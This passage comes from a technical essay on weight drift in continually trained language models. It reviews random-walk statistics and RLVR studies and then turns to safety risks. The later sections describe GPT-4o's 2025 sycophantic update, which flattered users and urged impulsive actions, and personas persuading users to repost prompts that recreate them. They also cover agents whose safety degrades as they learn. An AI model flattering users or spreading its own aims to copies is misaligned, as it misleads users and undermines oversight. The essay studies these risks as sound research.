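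A stronger pull reduces the offset more than it reduces the noise. Doubling k to 0.02 halves the offset to 2.5 but lowers the standard deviation only to 5. With k = 0.001, the offset is 50 and the standard deviation is 22, so the bias is again larger than the noise. This happens because the effect of each update fades over about 1/k later updates. At k = 0.01 this is 100 updates, too few for the accumulated bias to exceed the noise, but at k = 0.001 it is 1,000, which is enough.

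The anchors also behave differently once the bias disappears, for instance because the developer corrects a flaw in the reward. With a fixed anchor and k = 0.01, the remaining offset halves every 69 updates. A model whose anchor moved with it has nothing to pull it back, so it stays near 500. The same applies to changes the developer wanted.

### What the one-dimensional process leaves out

A real model has billions of weights, and in that many dimensions a pull towards the anchor doesn't bring the model back to it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed the same process, with a pull and noise but no bias, in very many dimensions. When each update's noise has a total variance of 1 and k is 0.01, the model moves away like a free random walk for about 50 updates, then wanders around a sphere of radius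 7.1 centred on the anchor. In one dimension it would cross the anchor repeatedly, but in thousands of dimensions it would return only if every coordinate were close to the anchor's at the same time. The radius also depends on the total noise. If each of 10,000 coordinates has a noise variance of 1, the model stays about 709 from the anchor, although each coordinate is typically only 7 away.

The strength of the pull also varies with direction, because k depends on F. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the answers to the prompts used for the penalty, F and the pull are both zero in that direction, and the model can walk freely along it even with a fixed anchor. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that the directions with the weakest pull dominate the path after enough steps, even if those directions are relatively few.

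The loss, the quantity that training minimises, can pull a model back without any anchor. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* that training a linear regression on random batches of data follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a continuous-time relative of the process with a fixed anchor. The minimum of the regularised loss takes the anchor's place. Because that minimum depends on the current training data, this pull leads to the vetted checkpoint only if the checkpoint is already the best solution for those data.

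The pull of the loss can also be very weak. When Kunin and colleagues resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had already converged, the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and their squared distance from their starting values was still growing after ten more passes through the data.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, separate directed from random movement in evolution strategies, a training method that tries random changes to the weights and combines them according to their rewards. Their formula splits the displacement into a signal, which moves towards the optimum, and a diffusion term made of accumulated noise. Along directions that don't affect the reward, the signal vanishes but the diffusion continues. They expect the squared distance to grow in proportion to the number of updates, and in a language model with 4 billion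 weights the distance roughly doubled, from 87 to 173, between one task and four. In their account, this movement eventually damages general abilities even though it doesn't affect the task being trained.

The process also assumes a constant bias, but the bias can depend on the model's own state. Suppose a model with a certain habit attracts users who reward it, so each update adds a push of c times the current offset. The net pull toward the anchor is then k − c. With c = 0.02 and k = 0.01, the offset grows by 1% per update and doubles about every 70 updates, even though the anchor is fixed. If the developer resets the anchor at every step, any positive c causes exponential growth.

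Correlated noise delays the crossover. If noise terms one step apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further step, the long-run variance is 19 times larger than for independent noise of the same size, and the crossover moves from 400 to about 7,600 updates. Before that, a run of similar noise terms can easily look like a bias.

### How to tell the walks apart

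The distance a model has moved isn't enough to tell which kind of walk it took. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026), a study of image-generating networks and ways of averaging their weights, gives one network's displacement over five successive windows of 1,000 steps, which averaged 68 per window. If the network had moved in the same direction in every window, the total would be 342, and if the directions were independent, it would be about 153. The paper notes that a large displacement may reflect "directed progress, stochastic motion, or both".

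One test is to see how fast the displacement grows with time. Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, computed the squared distance between a network's weights at step t and at step t + τ, averaged it over many values of t, and fitted the result to

$$\text{squared displacement}\;\propto\;\tau^{\alpha}$$

A random walk has an exponent α of 1, and a straight path has an exponent of 2. An exponent below 1 means the steps partly cancel. In a small image classifier, the exponent at longer lags was above 1 early in training and fell to 0.78 after about 21,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the early exponent was 2.

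The exponent depends on the time span. In the one-dimensional process without a pull, the exponent near n updates is 1 + n/(n + 400), so it is 1.02 after 10 updates, 1.2 after 100 and 1.96 after 10,000. A value near 1 over a short period therefore doesn't rule out a bias. Correlated noise also raises the exponent above 1 over short periods, even without a bias, and Chen and colleagues attribute their high early exponents to occasional large jumps. The exponent also depends on what the researcher measures. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports exponents of about 1 in the weights but only about 0.2 in behaviour for the same language models late in pretraining.

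If the step size is known, the displacement can be compared with that of a free random walk. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) uses η√D, the distance that D independent steps of size η would cover. One layer moved only 0.30 of that distance over long spans late in training, which suggests that successive steps partly cancelled.

A related measure, which *The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls path efficiency, divides the net displacement by the total path length. A straight line has an efficiency of 1. For a driftless walk in many dimensions with steps of equal size, it is about 1/√n, or 0.01 after 10,000 updates. Adding the bias of 0.05 raises it to only 0.051, because most of each update is still noise. Such a low efficiency does not mean the movement is aimless, since it is five times the value for a random walk and nearly all of the net displacement comes from the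 bias.

The angle between updates is a more direct test. If the noise has a total variance of 1 spread over many dimensions, the average cosine between two updates is b²/(b² + s²), or 0.0025 in the example. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) gives the typical cosine between independent random vectors in N dimensions as about 1/√N. With 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, four times the average produced by the bias. But 20 updates form 190 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the error to about 0.0007, so the average cosine would be more than three standard errors above zero.

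A bias that takes 1,600 updates to detect along one line can therefore be detected within 20 when all the weights are available. This calculation assumes that the noise is spread evenly across directions. Real updates may be concentrated in a smaller set of directions, which makes chance agreement more common, so the baseline has to be measured. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics* measures it for directions of high curvature in the loss by comparing 100 independently initialised networks.

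Comparing updates that are far apart in time helps to separate bias from correlated noise. If neighbouring noise terms have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.005 at a lag of 50 steps and 0.00003 at a lag of 100, while the bias in the example contributes 0.0025 at every lag. *The Order Is The Message* records the average cosine between gradients at lags of 1 to 50 steps.

Random and directed walks should be compared by their updates rather than their positions, because positions can look strongly aligned even when the walk has no direction. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024) defines mean directional similarity as the average cosine over all pairs of points on a training path, which is 1 for a straight path from the origin. If the points are measured from the starting weights, a driftless walk in many dimensions scores 2/3. This is because the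 positions after s and t updates, with s < t, share the first s updates and so have a cosine of √(s/t).

Finally, a developer can check whether early updates predict later ones by measuring the cosine between the displacement over the first half of the updates and the displacement over the second half. For a driftless walk with independent steps, this cosine is close to zero, however far the walk has gone. In the example with many dimensions, it is 0.33 after 400 updates and 0.93 after 10,000.

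### Why driftless walks look like trends

Suppose a developer scores every version of a model on a safety test and fits a straight line to the scores. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variance that the line accounts for. Nelson and Kang (1983) found in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that R² is around 0.44 for a random walk with no trend, regardless of sample length.

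Each position in a random walk is the sum of all the steps before it. If the first 100 steps happen to add up to +15, every later position is 15 higher than it would otherwise be. The effect of a chance run of steps therefore persists, whereas independent errors would average out. Collecting more data doesn't remove this effect, because a long random walk has the same statistical shape as a short one when both are rescaled to the same size.

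Conventional significance tests make matters worse because they treat the deviations from the line as independent, although neighbouring deviations in a random walk are almost equal. Thousands of points then count as thousands of independent pieces of evidence. Nelson and Kang report that such tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend, and that a standard correction for correlated errors only partly solves the problem. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, reached a similar conclusion analytically for F tests, which test whether a regression explains anything. They found the Durbin–Watson statistic more useful. It compares the change from one deviation to the next with the size of the deviations, and is near 2 when the deviations are independent and near 0 when neighbouring deviations are almost equal.

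Removing the fitted line from a random walk produces another false pattern. Nelson and Kang showed in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) that the remainder appears to have a cycle with a period of about 0.83 of the sample length.

The fitted line still describes the path the model happened to take. Phillips (2010), in *The Mysteries of Trend*, explains that a random walk can be built from smooth functions of time, with coefficients that remain random even in an infinite sample. A second run would therefore have a different slope, and neither slope would predict where the model goes next.

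The remedy is to analyse the changes between versions instead of their positions. According to course notes from Reed College, when one random walk is regressed on another, unrelated one, the test statistic grows without limit as the sample gets longer. Using the changes instead returns false positives to their normal rate. The developer can test for a trend by checking whether the average change differs from zero. In the one-dimensional process without a pull, 10,000 updates give an estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. The average change depends only on the first and last positions, so a smooth-looking path between them adds no evidence of a bias.

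Principal component analysis, or PCA, has the same weakness in many dimensions. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers often use the leading components to plot how a network's weights move during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that for a long driftless walk in many dimensions, the leading component accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance. The walk's position along that component follows half a cosine wave over time, moving smoothly from one extreme to the other. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the theory.

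The curve is smooth because independent steps in many dimensions are almost perpendicular and, under the paper's assumptions, almost equal in length. The inner product of two positions is then proportional to the number of steps they share. The shape of the curves depends only on these inner products. They are nearly the same for every such walk, and the solutions are cosine waves. The slowest wave has the largest variance because chance excursions persist, as they do in the regression.

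Half a cosine wave is also close to a straight line. A calculation for the same walk shows that fitting a straight line in time to each coordinate accounts for 60% of the total variance, almost as much as the leading component. This is higher than Nelson and Kang's 0.44 because the total gives more weight to the coordinates that wander furthest, which tend to have the steepest fitted slopes.

The leading component is therefore evidence of direction only if its share is well above 61%. With the bias of 0.05, the share is about 74% after 400 updates and 97% after 10,000. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made this comparison for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. Its components largely matched those of a random walk, except that the leading one was larger, particularly at the end of training. They concluded that the network moves in a consistent direction over relatively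 long spans of training.

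## Which kind of walk do language models take during training?

Measurements on language models show a mixture of the two walks. When a model trains on one task with a fixed reward, part of the movement keeps the same direction for hundreds of steps, and that part produces most of the gain in accuracy. But much of the distance the weights travel is hard to distinguish from a random walk. The consistent direction usually changes when the task changes.

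### Straight paths under a fixed reward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest set of measurements in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, which covers 12 RLVR runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Most runs trained on mathematics, and one trained on following instructions that a program can check. For each weight that changed during a run, they fitted a straight line to its value against the training step and computed R². They did the same for the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers that the starting model had written to competition problems. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the log-probabilities comes from the model.

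| | Weights, median R² | Weights above 0.7 | Tokens, median R² | Tokens above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 RLVR runs | 0.73–0.87 | 70–82% | 0.73–0.84 | 61–74% |
| Main run (1.5 billion weights) | 0.85 | 79% | 0.83 | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 26% | 0.34 | 21% |
| Driftless walk (calculated) | 0.44 | 25% | 0.44 | 25% |

Wang and colleagues treat 0.7 as the threshold for strong linearity. This threshold is lenient, because about a quarter of the weights in a driftless walk would pass it, but every RLVR run is still far above the driftless values.

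The supervised run's weights have almost exactly the median and the share above 0.7 that a random walk would give, so this test detects no direction in its path. However, the run is a poor control for the others because it used a different model, different data and a learning rate 1,000 times that of the main run. The contrast may therefore have little to do with the difference between supervised and reinforcement learning.

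The medians also give a rough estimate of the bias's strength. For a walk with constant bias and independent noise to have a median R² of 0.85, the offset from the bias must be about twice the standard deviation of the accumulated noise at the end of the run. The run would then last about four times as long as it takes to reach the crossover, where bias and noise contribute equally. This calculation assumes that every weight has the same ratio of bias to noise, which is unlikely.

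Rare jumps can't account for 70% or more of weights having an R² above 0.7. A weight that jumps once, exactly halfway through a run, has an R² of 0.75 without any steady trend. But if the jump is equally likely to come at any time, only about 26% of such weights exceed 0.7.

Wang and colleagues ruled out three other causes with further runs and measurements:

- **Small updates.** A very small change might look straight simply because it is small. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the model's accuracy on one mathematics competition from 0.42 to 0.32, but the median R² was still 0.84.
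- **The optimiser.** AdamW, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into updates, averages recent gradients, which could smooth a path. With plain gradient descent and no such averaging, the median was 0.81.
- **Earlier supervised training.** A model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR had the highest median of all, 0.87.

### Does noise make the path straight?

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with how little information the reward carries. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalizes correct steps in answers that end wrongly and rewards mistakes that the model later recovers from. In their account, the effects of rare patterns are lost in this noise, while patterns that successful answers often share keep pushing the weights in the same direction, and these pushes add up over many training steps.

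Single steps hardly show it. The correlation between one step's gradient and the main direction of the run was below 0.03. If all steps had the same length and a cosine of 0.03 with that direction, the common part would catch up with the accumulated noise after about 1,100 steps. (This is only a rough guide, since AdamW rescales each gradient before changing the weights.)

This describes how a weak bias becomes visible, but not how noise could create one. In the one-dimensional process of the previous section, more noise with the same bias always lowers R². Noise can straighten a path only by suppressing something that would otherwise bend it, such as the fine detail a model learns from clean examples.

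To test this, the researchers added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58 when they reversed it for single tokens and to 0.57 for whole sequences, but fell again with more noise. The increase covers little more than a third of the gap to the main RLVR run. Slower training could also explain it. Reversing the sign with probability p multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2p, so the model may have approached its optimum more slowly and spent more of the run moving towards it.

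The paper's theorem concerns the average gradient. Let p be the share of answers that succeed, σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the reward, and δ the change in the weights since the start. Let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of successful answers under the starting model. The GRPO gradient g then satisfies

$$\Big\|g-\frac{p}{\sigma}\,v\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\|K\|+2\kappa\big)\,\|\delta\|+\frac{2CL}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

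Here K is the covariance of those gradients among successful answers, κ limits how fast the gradients change as the weights move, L is the largest gradient of any answer, and C is a constant that depends on the curvature. The direction v never changes because it is defined by the starting model. Its coefficient p/σ stays between 0.5 and 2 while the success rate is between 20% and 80%. Close to the start, the right-hand side is small, so the average push has a nearly fixed direction.

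The theorem's main assumption is that training is "lazy", meaning that the gradient of each answer's log-probability barely changes over the whole run. The proof also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and assumes a fixed mix of prompts. Under these conditions the result is plausible, but it doesn't involve noise and isn't specific to reinforcement learning, since the gradient of any smooth loss stays near its initial value as long as the weights stay near theirs. The theorem therefore supports a steady bias early in training, but not the claim that noisy rewards make RLVR straighter than supervised learning.

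### One direction for each group of weights

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, approached the same question through prediction. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and saved a checkpoint at every step. For each tensor (an array of the network's weights), they subtracted the base model's weights from every checkpoint and found the single direction that accounts for most of the changes.

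Keeping only the part of each tensor's change that lay along its leading direction preserved nearly all of the model's gain in accuracy. The position along that direction also grew almost linearly with the training step, with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors.

Both findings need to be compared with a driftless walk, which also has a dominant direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's figure of 61% applies to positions measured from their average. Wei and colleagues measured from the starting point, which raises the share. With the start as the origin, the components of a long driftless walk have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, where

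$$\lambda_k\propto\frac{1}{(2k-1)^2},\qquad \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k\lambda_k}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx 0.81$$

In a walk with no preferred direction, the position along the leading component follows the first quarter of a sine wave, and a straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96. An R² of 0.98 is therefore only slightly higher than such a walk would give.

The same reasoning gives predictions about the forecasts made by RELEX. This method finds the leading direction from the first part of a run, fits a line to the model's position along that direction, and extends the line to later steps. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, Wei and colleagues compared forecasts from the first 75 steps with the weights that training produced. The table shows their measurements beside values calculated for an idealised walk in very many dimensions.

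| | Measured | Driftless walk | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading component's share of the top five (one tensor) | 81% | 84% | 100% |
| R² of the position along it | above 0.98 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Cosine between forecast and true change, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Cosine between forecast and true change, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Length of forecast change relative to true change, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1 |
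| Length of forecast change relative to true change, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 1 |

In the weights, the forecasts fail almost exactly as they would for a random walk. Each forecast extends a straight line, so its length grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the true distance grows more like the square root of that number. By step 500, the forecast is 2.7 times too long and points mostly in a different direction from the actual movement.

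Fitting the direction to all 500 steps leads to the same conclusion. The true change at step 100 then has a cosine of 0.50 with its projection on the leading direction, compared with the 0.62 that a driftless walk would give.

### What the forecasts get right

Accuracy is a different matter. The table shows how the forecast models scored on MATH when RELEX had seen only the first 50 steps.

| Model | Base model | 500 real steps | Forecast, step 100 | Forecast, step 500 | Forecast, step 1,000 |
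|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 79.8% | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 22.7% |

We would not expect a random walk to make a model better at mathematics, however smooth its leading component looks. Moving further along a direction found in 50 steps brought two of the models to within 1.5 percentage points of what 500 steps of training achieved. This is much stronger evidence that training follows a direction than the quality of the linear fit is.

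Most of the gain had already appeared in the forecast for step 100, though. Extending the forecast to step 500 added 3.1 and 4.3 points for the two smaller models and almost nothing for the largest, which peaked at 86.2% at step 400. The paper's abstract gives an extrapolation from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example of continued improvement, but all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. Observing 125 steps instead of 50 raised the step-1,000 scores to 71.6% for the smallest model and 85.6% for the largest, but the middle model's score fell to 50.9%. Training stopped at step 500, so there is no real checkpoint to compare with the forecasts for step 1,000.

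The results for weights and accuracy are compatible if the change in each tensor contains a small useful part and a large amount of noise that barely affects the answers. The leading direction is a kind of weighted average over the observed steps, so it keeps what those steps have in common. Extending it enlarges the useful part and some noise, and the model improves until the enlarged change starts to harm it. Wei and colleagues similarly describe their method as removing noise. In their comparison, using five or ten directions instead of one lowered accuracy at step 500 by about one point.

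Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with a jump equivalent to 100 more steps in the direction those 20 had taken, so each round of training could correct the last prediction. After 180 real steps the model reached an accuracy of 0.38 on a mathematics competition, which took ordinary training about 1,100 steps. A direction estimated from 20 steps therefore remained useful for the next 100. A single long jump also worked. When they extended the first 300 steps, results were best at around step 900 and worse beyond it.

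The two papers agree less well about the weights themselves. In the main run of Wang and colleagues, the median suggests that the bias had reached twice the accumulated noise by the end. If the same had been true by step 500 of the run that Wei and colleagues analysed, the forecast from 75 steps would have a cosine of about 0.64 with the true change, not 0.35.

Several differences could account for this. The runs used different data. The measures also differ, since a median over weights counts each weight equally, while a cosine depends mostly on the weights that move furthest. The early steps may also point in a different direction from later ones. Wang and colleagues advise starting an extrapolation after 20% to 30% of the available steps, to avoid an unstable initial phase.

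### Replications and objections

According to Wei and colleagues, the developers of an earlier method, AlphaRL, also found a single dominant direction with linear growth in reinforcement learning. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, AlphaRL raised accuracy on MATH above that of the base model in all three cases, but by less than RELEX did. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) refers to extensive evidence that most of the improvement in reasoning lies in the leading component of the weight updates. This claim concerns the total change in a weight matrix, which can have this structure even if the model took a winding path to it.

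In a 2026 paper cited by Wei and colleagues, Chen and others object that the leading component needn't evolve linearly, and they train a separate predictor to follow curved paths. Wei and colleagues' own results are mixed. A small neural network fitted to the position along the leading direction did slightly better than a straight line at step 500 (72.1% against 71.6%), but a cubic polynomial failed completely beyond the observed steps.

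Claims about simple structure need a random control. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) estimated how many dimensions the gradients of language models occupy, then repeated the estimate after replacing each gradient with a random vector of the same length. It used only a few dozen gradients in a space of billions of dimensions, and that few vectors appear to occupy few dimensions even if they are random. For a model with about 3 billion weights, the estimate for the real gradients was clearly below the control, but for one with 7 billion the two estimates were practically the same.

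Comparing separate runs from the same base model provides another control. If the data push the model in some direction, the runs should move the same way, whereas independent random walks in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular. *GRRR* (2026) compared the runs in eight pairs, using the cosine between matrices that describe how each run rotated the base model's weights. In one pair, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had the same data and training budget, and the cosine was 0.98. For other pairs from a shared base model, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.146, which the paper interprets as a weak but real common bias.

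The value of 0.98 is surprising if most of the movement is noise. It may be this high because runs on the same data also share some of their sampling noise. It comes from a single pair of runs, but it suggests that the data and the amount of training determine the direction more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning does. This is another reason not to attribute the contrast in the first table to the choice of method.

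### How divergence from the starting model grows

As shown earlier, the KL divergence from the starting model should grow linearly with the number of updates if their directions are independent, and quadratically if the updates all point in the same direction.

The token measurements of Wang and colleagues suggest that divergence from the starting policy π₀ grows roughly quadratically within a single run. If the log-probability of each answer y changes by the same amount g(y) at every step, then after t steps the policy is proportional to π₀(y)exp(t g(y)). Repeated re-anchoring on one reward produces the same form. For small changes, the policy's divergence from π₀ is about ½t² times the variance of g. The measured log-probabilities were not perfectly linear, so the divergence would grow somewhat less regularly. The tokens whose probabilities changed most tended to have the straightest paths.

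The weights in a short GRPO run give less clear evidence, because the learning rate fell linearly over the run. That flattens any curve of distance from the start. Hoy and colleagues trained on a single task for 79 steps and found that the squared distance levelled off after about 50, which they take as a sign of targeted updates. With steps proportional to the learning rate, a driftless walk would have covered 95% of its final squared distance by step 50, and a straight path 75%. The plateau therefore doesn't show that anything besides the falling learning rate was limiting how far the weights moved.

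Evolution strategies, a gradient-free method that the same researchers studied, came much closer to the theory. The researchers predicted the squared distance from the step size, the number of weights and the number of random trials per step, without fitting anything. Over 500 steps, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction for two models with 3 and 4 billion weights. A random walk accurately describes nearly all the movement in the weights under this method, even though accuracy on the task rises.

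Hoy and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in sequence (an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and the reading-comprehension test BoolQ) and measured the KL divergence on each task's test questions after every stage. Neither method had an anchor. The table's two middle columns are calculated from the medians of the four single-stage divergences, and the last column is the measured average over three repetitions.

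| Method and test questions | Independent directions (sum) | Same direction (square roots added) | Measured from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, Countdown | 0.52 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Evolution strategies, mathematics | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Evolution strategies, BoolQ | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| GRPO, Countdown | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| GRPO, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO, BoolQ | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.19 |

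In five of the six cases, the divergence from the base model is slightly above the sum of the divergences from each stage, and far below what it would be if every stage had moved the model in the same direction. In the sixth, it is below the sum because the stages partly cancelled out. One repetition had moved far from the base model on BoolQ questions while training on chemistry, and training on BoolQ then moved it back toward the base model. The chemistry results are excluded because they are too unstable, with single stages moving some repetitions by more than 3 nats.

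The weights fit the same description. Under GRPO, their distance from the base model grew from 1.00 after one task to 1.84 after four. Four changes of equal size would give a distance of 2 if they were perpendicular and 4 if they were parallel, so training on a new task seems to move the weights in a mostly new direction. *GRRR* found the same for reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, where the cosine between the changes in the two stages stayed below 0.008.

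### Training that has little left to learn

In all of the RLVR runs, the model was still improving or had only recently stopped. Weights can keep moving long after a model stops improving, as Kunin and colleagues found in image classifiers. In the network that Chen and colleagues studied, though, the later steps partly cancelled each other out.

Language models behave similarly in pretraining. Early in training, the layer Wilam measured in a code model moved 0.65 times as far as a free random walk would have. Late in training, the ratio fell to the 0.30 given earlier. The learning rate was constant, so smaller steps can't explain the decline.

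The weights also kept moving after the behaviour had settled. Wilam measured how well the model predicted tokens that Python's grammar largely determines. For most constructs, its predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons that responded most strongly to each construct was still changing at the end. Where the comparison was possible, only 14% of the neurons in the set at the 4% mark were still in it at the last checkpoint.

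A directed phase can therefore end when the model has nothing more to learn from the reward. The model then wanders slowly, which may leave the tested behaviour intact. But the phase can also end badly. In RLVR, Wang and colleagues saw the straight path break down near entropy collapse, the point where a model's answers lose most of their variety. They could not tell whether the collapse ended the linear phase or followed from its end.

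### What carries over to updates after deployment

The RLVR experiments most closely match the case of a developer who keeps training a deployed model on one task with the same automatic check. Such a model should have a persistent bias while it is still improving, and its behaviour would drift faster than the square root of the number of updates. The step limit would not prevent this. Wang and colleagues used clipping but no KL penalty in their runs. Wei and colleagues used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which limits the divergence only to 1,000 nats for rewards between 0 and 1. Training therefore produces the straight paths when no anchor effectively restrains it.

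A model whose tasks keep changing is closer to the experiment with four tasks, where divergences roughly added up. But four stages are too few to reveal a weak common direction. If pairs of updates have an average cosine of ρ and all updates are the same size, the common part of the total change becomes as large as the independent part after about 1/ρ updates. With the cosines that *GRRR* found between separate runs from one base model, this would take between about 7 and 330 updates. Those runs were not successive updates to the same model, so the range only shows how much the result depends on ρ, which is hard to estimate from a short sequence.

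The largest gap concerns the reward. Feedback after deployment often comes from users or from a model trained to predict their preferences, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for learned reward models. Such rewards are noisy, which in their account favours a straight path, but repeatedly retraining the reward model would change the direction of the push. They expect training to follow a path made of several straight pieces when the mix of prompts changes over time, but they haven't tested this.

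Scale and duration are also open questions. Wang and colleagues left models with more than 100 billion weights and the standard form of PPO to future work. Their longest comparison with ordinary training covered 1,200 steps. A deployed model may receive updates for much longer, with pauses and changes of data in between, and none of these studies included a run like that.

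## What pushes a deployed model's updates in one direction, and does direction matter more than distance?

Updates have a bias when something repeatedly pushes them the same way. Before release, developers choose the training tasks and can remove those that teach bad habits. After release, much of the training data comes from the work people give the model. A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes this as a new phase of training with a new objective, which is to do well at the job at hand. By default, nobody selects the data with the model's values in mind, and the post predicts that the model will become more like whatever kind of agent scores well.

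The post calls updates unbounded if the model can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the developer tested before release. A step limit doesn't make updates bounded in this sense, but a strong enough penalty with a fixed anchor can. According to the post, the risks are also smaller if the updates are readable, like notes in a text file, because a developer can then inspect or delete them.

### Where a steady push comes from

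The simplest source of updates in one direction is a reward that errs the same way every time, such as a reward model that slightly overrates confident answers in every batch. A reward can also measure the job accurately and still reinforce unwanted behavior. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

Training on data from earlier versions of the model also pushes updates in one direction, because one version's habits become part of the next version's training material. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that misalignment can pass between models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. In the one-dimensional process, this kind of feedback makes drift grow exponentially when the anchor resets at every step.

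Copies of a model can also pass habits to one another if they share a memory or a set of weights. Averaging updates from many copies reduces their independent noise but not the bias they share. With the earlier bias of 0.05 and noise of 1, the accumulated bias takes 400 updates to match the accumulated noise. If each update is an average over 1,000 copies, the noise falls to about 0.03, and the bias exceeds it from the first update.

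The post adds a reason from Alex Mallen to worry about sharing. A model that wants long-term influence has a motive to pass that aim on to later copies, so such aims should spread more readily than others. The known cases so far are indirect, in that some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate them elsewhere.

Finally, a model may revise its values by reflecting on them. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as a utilitarian treats ordinary moral rules as ways to increase welfare. A model that keeps learning can retain such conclusions after a conversation ends, while one with no lasting memory loses them. Reflection is the most speculative source of directional change, and the post notes that several researchers disagree about whether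 models will reflect on their goals. It is also hard to predict in which direction reflection would move a model's values.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

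OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. The GPT‑4o update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

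A small change in weighting can reverse the direction of a push. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off for flattery and user ratings add one point. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, flattery costs the model 0.4 points on balance. If its share falls to 40%, flattery earns 0.2 points, and every later update on the same reward makes the model more flattering. (These numbers are only an illustration. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

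Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to detect a flaw in those ratings.

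By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch.

People at OpenAI trained and reviewed the GPT-4o update, then chose to launch it. An automatic system that learned from the same ratings would face the same push, but nobody would have to approve the result. The change in GPT-4o was also large enough for people to notice within days. If it had been spread over hundreds of small updates, each version would have seemed almost the same as the last.

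### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that train on tasks they generate themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. The researchers trained two models, each with 7 billion weights, this way for 200 steps, and every 10 steps they measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. That rate clearly trended downward in both models, even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

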